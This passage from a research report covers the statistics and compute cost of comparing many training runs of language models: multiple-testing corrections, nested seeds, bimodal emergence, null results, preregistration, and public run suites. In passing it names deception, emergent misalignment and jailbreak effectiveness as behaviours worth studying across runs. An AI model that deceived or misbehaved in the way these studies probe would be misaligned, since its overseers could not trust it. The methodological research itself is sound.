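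The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many features rise and fall together, because the tests then partly repeat one another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses the Holm correction, which applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser threshold to each successive one. The paper applies the correction separately to seven groups of related tests, the largest of which has 150 tests.

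### Copies of the same pretraining run

Seeds are nested when several post-training runs with different seeds start from each pretraining run, as in the 150 refusal models. Treating these runs as independent makes chance results look significant. Suppose researchers have ten pretraining runs with four nearly identical copies of each, and analyse them as 40 independent runs. They would count any correlation stronger than 0.31, positive or negative, as significant. But with only ten independent runs, an irrelevant structure would produce a correlation that strong about 38% of the time.

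The simplest solution is to average the copies of each run before computing the correlation. The copies are still useful because averaging makes the measure more reliable. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points across pretraining runs and 2 points across post-training seeds of the same run, the reliability is 0.69 with one copy per run and 0.90 with the average of four. For a true correlation of 0.7 and a perfectly measured structure, using four copies instead of one lowers the number of pretraining runs needed from 21 to 16, though no number of copies could lower it below 14.

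The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with the MultiBERTs, deals with nested seeds and a limited test set together. In outline, it works like this:

1. Draw a new set of pretraining seeds at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Compute the result for these seeds and examples, averaging over the post-training seeds of each pretraining run.
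4. Repeat many times and see how much the result varies.

Ignoring the variation between seeds or between test items can make a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, one applied throughout pretraining and the other only in additional training at the end. The bias score was 0.192 for the first and 0.256 for the second. The difference had a p-value of 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the apparent advantage of the first method could well be due to chance.

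For a cross-run test, researchers could recompute the correlation in step 3. This would extend the method, since Sellam and colleagues' proof covers averages such as accuracy. Resampling can't make up for having very few runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated a similar procedure with two runs per training method. In conditions like those of their own experiment, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 73 to 84% of the time.

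### Rare behaviours

If 5% of training runs produce a certain behaviour, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Three runs would miss it 86% of the time, and ten would miss it 60% of the time. If only 1% of runs produce the behaviour, it takes 299. This matters for deception, where the worry may be the occasional run that turns out badly.

Such bad runs occur in ordinary training. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Most had similar accuracy, but the worst tenth were at least two percentage points below the median, and the worst was eight points below it. A pilot study of ten runs would usually contain none of the worst 5%.

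Seeing the behaviour once is also far from enough to explain it. Only about three of the 59 runs would be expected to show it, and many structures will happen to be strong in those same three runs.

### When runs split into two groups

Sometimes a behaviour is present in many runs and absent in many others, with few runs in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained enough models to see this clearly. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each model size, and at many sizes the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed.

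They found similar splits in language tasks. When trained to turn statements into questions, most of 80 six-layer models learned the grammatical rule and scored 100% on unfamiliar sentences, while some learned to move the first auxiliary verb and scored 0%. In another experiment, they made 80 copies of a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained the copies further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models failed to answer in the right format and scored near 0%, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. These 80 models started with mostly the same weights, so they may vary less than fully separate pretraining runs would.

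The splits remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers, so they aren't just a result of marking answers right or wrong, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group for both language tasks (p < 0.001 for the multiple-choice questions). The models' training loss did form a single smooth group, so it would not have revealed the split.

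An average hides the split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. If 80% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 80%, which no run scored. The average can also rise because more runs succeed, even if the successful runs are no better than before. Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. The chance of learning a skill may grow gradually with model size, but a researcher who trains one model per size sees a jump when a run first succeeds.

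In a cross-run test, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between runs that learn a skill and runs that don't, and its size depends on how many runs are in each group. Suppose a structure is on average two standard deviations stronger in the runs that learn the skill. If half the runs learn it, the correlation is about 0.71, but if only 5% do, it's about 0.40. The formula therefore gives 14 runs in the first case and 47 in the second, even though the structure is related to the skill in the same way in both. The figure of 47 is also doubtful, because only two or three of those runs would have learned the skill and the data would be far from normally distributed. It would be clearer to report how well the structure separates the two groups, and then whether it predicts anything within each group.

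If a test uses only a few runs, they may all succeed or all fail, leaving no second group to compare. When 80% of runs succeed, the chance of this is 52% with three runs and 33% with five.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of split to a mechanism. The study used the ten Pythia seeds at each size and tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Where the ability appeared, it appeared abruptly, at the same time as attention to the previous token and to the token to be copied. Copying the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the patterns matter within a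 run. Comparing seeds could test the claim further in the smaller models, but not in the larger ones, because every larger run succeeded.

### Null results from few runs

Most experiments use far fewer runs than a correlation requires. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper in an earlier review used five seeds or fewer. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 articles on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in 48, including 24 that relied on a single fixed seed. In one set of experiments from November 2026, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* still used only three to five seeds for models of up to 64 million parameters and one to three for models of 163 or 431 million.

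Three to five seeds can be enough to compare the averages of two training methods when the difference is large. Ginjala and colleagues calculated that one to five seeds per method would detect a moderate difference on three of their four fairness measures, but that the fourth would need 94. They say these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude because they come from six runs. Even when comparing averages, a test on very few runs may be unable to give a low p-value. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two methods with three runs each, and every run of one method beat every run of the other. The rank test it used still gave a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per method.

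With only five or ten runs, failing to detect a correlation is very weak evidence that none exists. If the true correlation is 0.5, a test with five runs has about a 12% chance of detecting it. If the observed correlation is exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval is −0.88 to 0.88 with five runs and −0.63 to 0.63 with ten.

To show that a relationship is negligible, researchers need a different test. They choose the largest correlation they would be willing to ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Knopov and Shvai did this for differences between training methods. Two methods for training an image model had average scores within 0.006 of each other, and they tested whether the true difference was below 0.01. With two runs per method, they had only about a 3% chance of showing this, even if the methods were identical. For an 80% chance, they would have needed about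 12.

The same approach works for correlations but takes many runs. If the true correlation is zero, about 93 runs give an 80% chance of showing that it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. That is slightly more than the 85 runs needed to detect a correlation of 0.3.

### Preregistration and held-out runs

The Bonferroni correction covers only the tests that researchers count. Researchers also choose the layer, the token position, the prompts and which runs to exclude, and each choice is another chance to find a correlation by luck. Preregistration means writing these choices down before seeing the results. Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction and a rule for interpreting the outcome in advance. Ginjala and colleagues chose one main fairness measure beforehand and decided to keep it only if, at the main design setting, the seed changed it at least 1.5 times as much as their design variable did.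 The actual ratio was 2.8.

A few pilot runs can help with planning, for example by showing whether the behaviour varies at all. Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving these runs out of the final test, since otherwise the test reuses data that determined the number of runs. When they used five pilot runs per method to plan for 80% power, the resulting experiments achieved only 60 to 66%, partly because small pilots often underestimate the variation between seeds. Planning with a deliberately high estimate of that variation raised the power to between 78 and 80%, but required more runs.

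Held-out runs protect against unrecorded choices, because researchers fix the structural measure before looking at those runs. However, holding out runs reduces statistical power. With 83 runs, testing all 1,000 features with a Bonferroni correction finds a true correlation of 0.5 about 80% of the time. A team could instead search through the features with 30 runs and test the best 20 on the other 53. The right feature would make the top 20 about 70% of the time and then pass the second test about 80% of the time, so the procedure would succeed only about 56% of the time. Training more runs for the second test could raise this to at most about 70%, the success rate of the search.

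## What the training runs cost

Thirty complete training runs of a language model with 1 billion parameters would cost roughly $100,000, while repeating only the post-training 30 times would cost about $2,000. Researchers can't use the cheaper design to answer the same questions, because all its models share the same pretraining.

### From operations to dollars

Training a language model takes approximately

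$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. To make a prediction at one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of $2ND$. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much, or $4ND$. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing tokens with one another in attention.

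Each DataDecide model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, so one run took about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations and all 75 took about $4.5 \times 10^{22}$. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as many operations.

The time this takes depends on the chips and how efficiently the software uses them. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. Each run used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 A100-hours. By the formula, each chip did about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly half its theoretical maximum.

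Older software was slower. *Pythia* (2023), the paper on the original Pythia models, lists 4,830 A100-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 300 billion tokens. At that speed, a DataDecide run would take about 1,610 hours. *Pythia* also lists 510, 1,030 and 2,540 hours for the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The PolyPythias runs used the same code and settings, so the 27 new runs at these three sizes, nine per size, probably took about 36,700 hours in total. The 18 runs at the two smallest sizes would add at most about 9,200 hours.

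The costs in the table are based on an A100 rental price of $2 an hour. This is a round number for illustration, not a quoted price, and the costs are proportional to it.

| Run population | Operations | A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 PolyPythias runs (70M, 160M and 410M) | $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 36,700 | $73,000 |
| 75 DataDecide runs (1B) | $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 121,000 | $242,000 |
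| Ten runs by Madaan and colleagues (7B) | $8.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 153,000 | $306,000 |

Retraining after mistakes also adds to a project's compute. Training one model of each size in the original Pythia suite took 136,070 A100-hours, but the project used four times that because the team trained every model on two versions of the data, then had to retrain both sets.

Measuring a finished model takes much less compute than training it. Madaan and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks on eight chips in 3.5 hours, using less than 0.2% of the compute needed to train the model. Saving compute by using fewer test questions can ruin the results. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short passage, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 percentage points with all 10,042 questions. With a published selection of 100 questions it was 2.06, so nearly all the apparent variation between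 runs was noise from using fewer questions.

### Thirty repeats of a frontier model

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes post-training and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less". The statement doesn't cover every model, so the largest may have used more.

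Thirty runs at that ceiling would take $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, about 67,000 times as many as the 75 DataDecide runs. At the speed and price assumed for the 7B models, each run would cost about $350 million and all 30 about $10 billion. Newer chips do more operations per dollar, so a company would pay less, but the 29 extra models would probably be no more capable than the first.

Smaller models are far more realistic for such a company. Training thirty 1-billion-parameter models would take less than 0.02% of the operations in a single $10^{26}$ run. With 10% of those operations, the company could train 30 models with 50 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens each. No public set of runs comes close to that size.

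### Cheaper designs

The cheapest way to get 30 new chat models is to repeat only the post-training. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 866,000 examples. If these average 500 tokens and the model sees each one twice, fine-tuning covers less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining did. If DPO costs about as much again, the total is roughly 2% of the cost of pretraining. This design suits studies of emergent misalignment, which fine-tuning produces. It is a poor choice for studying which jailbreaks work, because the post-training seed has little effect on that. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in their post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

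Researchers could also pretrain one model most of the way, then make copies and finish each with a different data order. If $R$ branches share the first fraction $s$ of pretraining, the total cost in complete runs is

$$s + R(1-s).$$

Training thirty branches that split off halfway through pretraining takes as much compute as 15.5 complete runs. If they split off after 90% of pretraining, it takes as much as 3.9. The branches start from the same weights, which makes their neurons and directions easier to compare. But they also share every structure that formed before the split, such as previous-token heads, which appear in the first 1% of Pythia's training. Late branches may not differ enough in behaviour either. The branches that Lu and colleagues made refused at different rates, but they had been trained on different kinds of text, not the same text in a different order.

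A compromise is to pretrain a few models and post-train each with several seeds. Six pretraining runs with five post-training seeds each produce 30 models, which researchers can compare to estimate how much of the variation comes from each stage. For a structure that forms in pretraining, though, the sample size is only six, so the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation were about 0.92 or higher.

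Very small models train quickly enough for researchers to run large samples. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) estimates that 2,160 training runs took 260 to 415 GPU-hours, or about 7 to 12 minutes each. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained models on tasks such as parity and sudoku, and its 45 small GPT-style models took about 50 minutes each. With runs this short, researchers can repeat an entire experiment on new runs or vary a training penalty at random. However, models trained only on tasks like sudoku don't show the behaviours that matter most for safety, such as refusing requests.

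Reusing public models costs almost nothing. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) needed about 24 GPU-hours to collect activations from existing Pythia models, and Trott did the whole study of previous-token heads on a 2022 Mac laptop. But researchers who reuse models can't choose the training data or add runs. Public runs also become less useful as a test when many teams search them for correlations, because every team's results depend on the same chance differences between runs. Researchers with a limited budget can sensibly explore in public models and save their money for new runs to test the best candidate claim.

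The next table compares the designs for a test that needs 30 runs. It assumes 100 billion tokens per pretraining run, the speeds listed for Pythia, and post-training at 2% of the cost of pretraining.

| Design | A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Differences it can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pretraining runs, 1B | 49,300 | $99,000 | Those from any stage of training |
| 30 pretraining runs, 160M | 10,500 | $21,000 | Those from any stage, in small models only |
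| Six pretraining runs with five post-training seeds each, 1B | 10,600 | $21,000 | How much each stage contributes |
| 30 branches after 90% of pretraining, 1B | 7,200 | $14,000 | Those from the last tenth of pretraining or later |
| 30 post-training seeds on an existing 1B model | 1,000 | $2,000 | Those from post-training |
| The existing refusal models | No training | Only the cost of measurement | Those in refusal, with the data and sizes already available |

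A test of whether the strength of the refusal direction predicts how often a model refuses should start with the existing models. Only the first design could then confirm the result in new 1B models. Thirty post-training seeds would be enough to test a claim about why some fine-tuning seeds produce more misalignment than others, and spending 50 times as much on pretraining would mostly add variation from another source. Those 30 seeds would all start from one pretrained model, so the result would apply only to that model and would be worth repeating on a second.

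### Seed variation in larger models

A test on small models is only useful for larger ones if the larger ones also vary between seeds, and there is some evidence that they vary less. Chang and colleagues compared three model sizes on one data recipe and found that the refusal profiles of different pretraining runs correlated at 0.784 with 150 million parameters, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with 1 billion. The runs were slightly more alike at the largest size, but there were only three per size. Trott also points to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that larger models trained on more data will represent the world in increasingly similar ways.

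The 7B models had very similar benchmark scores at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag and 0.87 on a set of science questions. But Madaan and colleagues varied only the initial weights, not the data order. Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly on particular inputs, as the 100 BERT classifiers did.

Other results don't suggest that variation disappears with size. The two unstable PolyPythias runs were both at the largest size in the suite. Schreiber and Goldstein found a sizeable difference between seeds even in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, though that variation came from fine-tuning. There seems to be no public set of repeated pretraining runs above 7 billion parameters.

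The model size needed probably depends on the behaviour. In Pythia, some smaller runs could continue a repeated sequence and others couldn't, but this split disappeared at the larger sizes. A harder ability may only begin to vary at a larger size. Madaan and colleagues' 7B models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, so a cross-run test on those scores would have been predicting noise. They also trained a 13B model, whose score jumped only after about 800 billion tokens.

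Changing the measure can sometimes reveal an ability earlier in training. The same 7B models averaged 37.5% on MMLU when the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead. Researchers who can't afford longer training could look for a similar early sign of the behaviour they want to study, but they would need to check that it predicts the behaviour in fully trained models.

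### Whether a small-model result carries over

Small models can show how the training of larger models usually proceeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much linguistic information the PolyPythias models represented, and how efficiently. The curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. They also fitted a five-state description of training to smaller models and applied it to the 410M runs. The resulting state counts fitted the final accuracy of the 410M runs with an $R^2$ of 0.96 or 0.97 when the description came from the 31M, 70M or 160M models, but only 0.18 when it came from the 14M models.

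Neither result shows that a correlation between a structure and a behaviour will hold at another model size. Two curves that both rise during training will correlate even if the differences between seeds in one are unrelated to those in the other, and the two unstable runs account for most of the variation in accuracy at 410M.

In the refusal experiments, the link between the refusal direction and differences in refusal was strongest at 1 billion parameters and weakest at 150 million. Someone who could afford only the smallest models might have dismissed the link, even though it was much stronger in the larger ones. Small models could also make a link look stronger than it is in large ones, because a behaviour that depends on one structure in a small model may have several pathways in a large one.

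A positive result in small models is best treated as a prediction to test in larger models, with the measure fixed in advance. Even ten 7B runs would be enough to detect only a strong correlation.

### Public suites and shared runs

Several run populations are already public:

| Suite | Pretraining runs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 50, from 14M to 410M parameters | No safety training |
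| DataDecide | 75 at 1B, plus smaller sizes | Three seeds per data recipe |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | BERT models, which don't chat |
| GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) | Ten, at 124M and 355M | Few runs, and only two sizes |

Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained versions of DataDecide models at 150M, 300M and 1B. The PolyPythias release also includes six extra 160M runs, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights. These six runs are too few for a correlation, but they could help show which source of randomness affects a structure.

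Combining different suites would bring back differences in data and design as confounders. It would be better for several universities to pool resources and train the same model with the same code and data, each using its own seeds. Ten groups could contribute three 1B runs each for about $10,000 per group. Hardware would differ between groups, but when Chang and colleagues repeated the original run with the same seed on different chips, they found no obvious sign of a separate hardware effect. If each group did several runs, researchers could also subtract the group's average.

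AI companies could contribute larger runs. Kaplan notes that they rarely share data about pretraining, but OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026 and Anthropic responded with its own. For a cross-run test, a company could publish a structural score and a behavioural score for each run without releasing any weights. Outsiders would have to trust the measurements and couldn't try a different measure. Releasing the models would be more useful, and for the ten 7B runs, the training, which is the expensive part, is already done. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the checkpoints from those runs were not public as of 2025.
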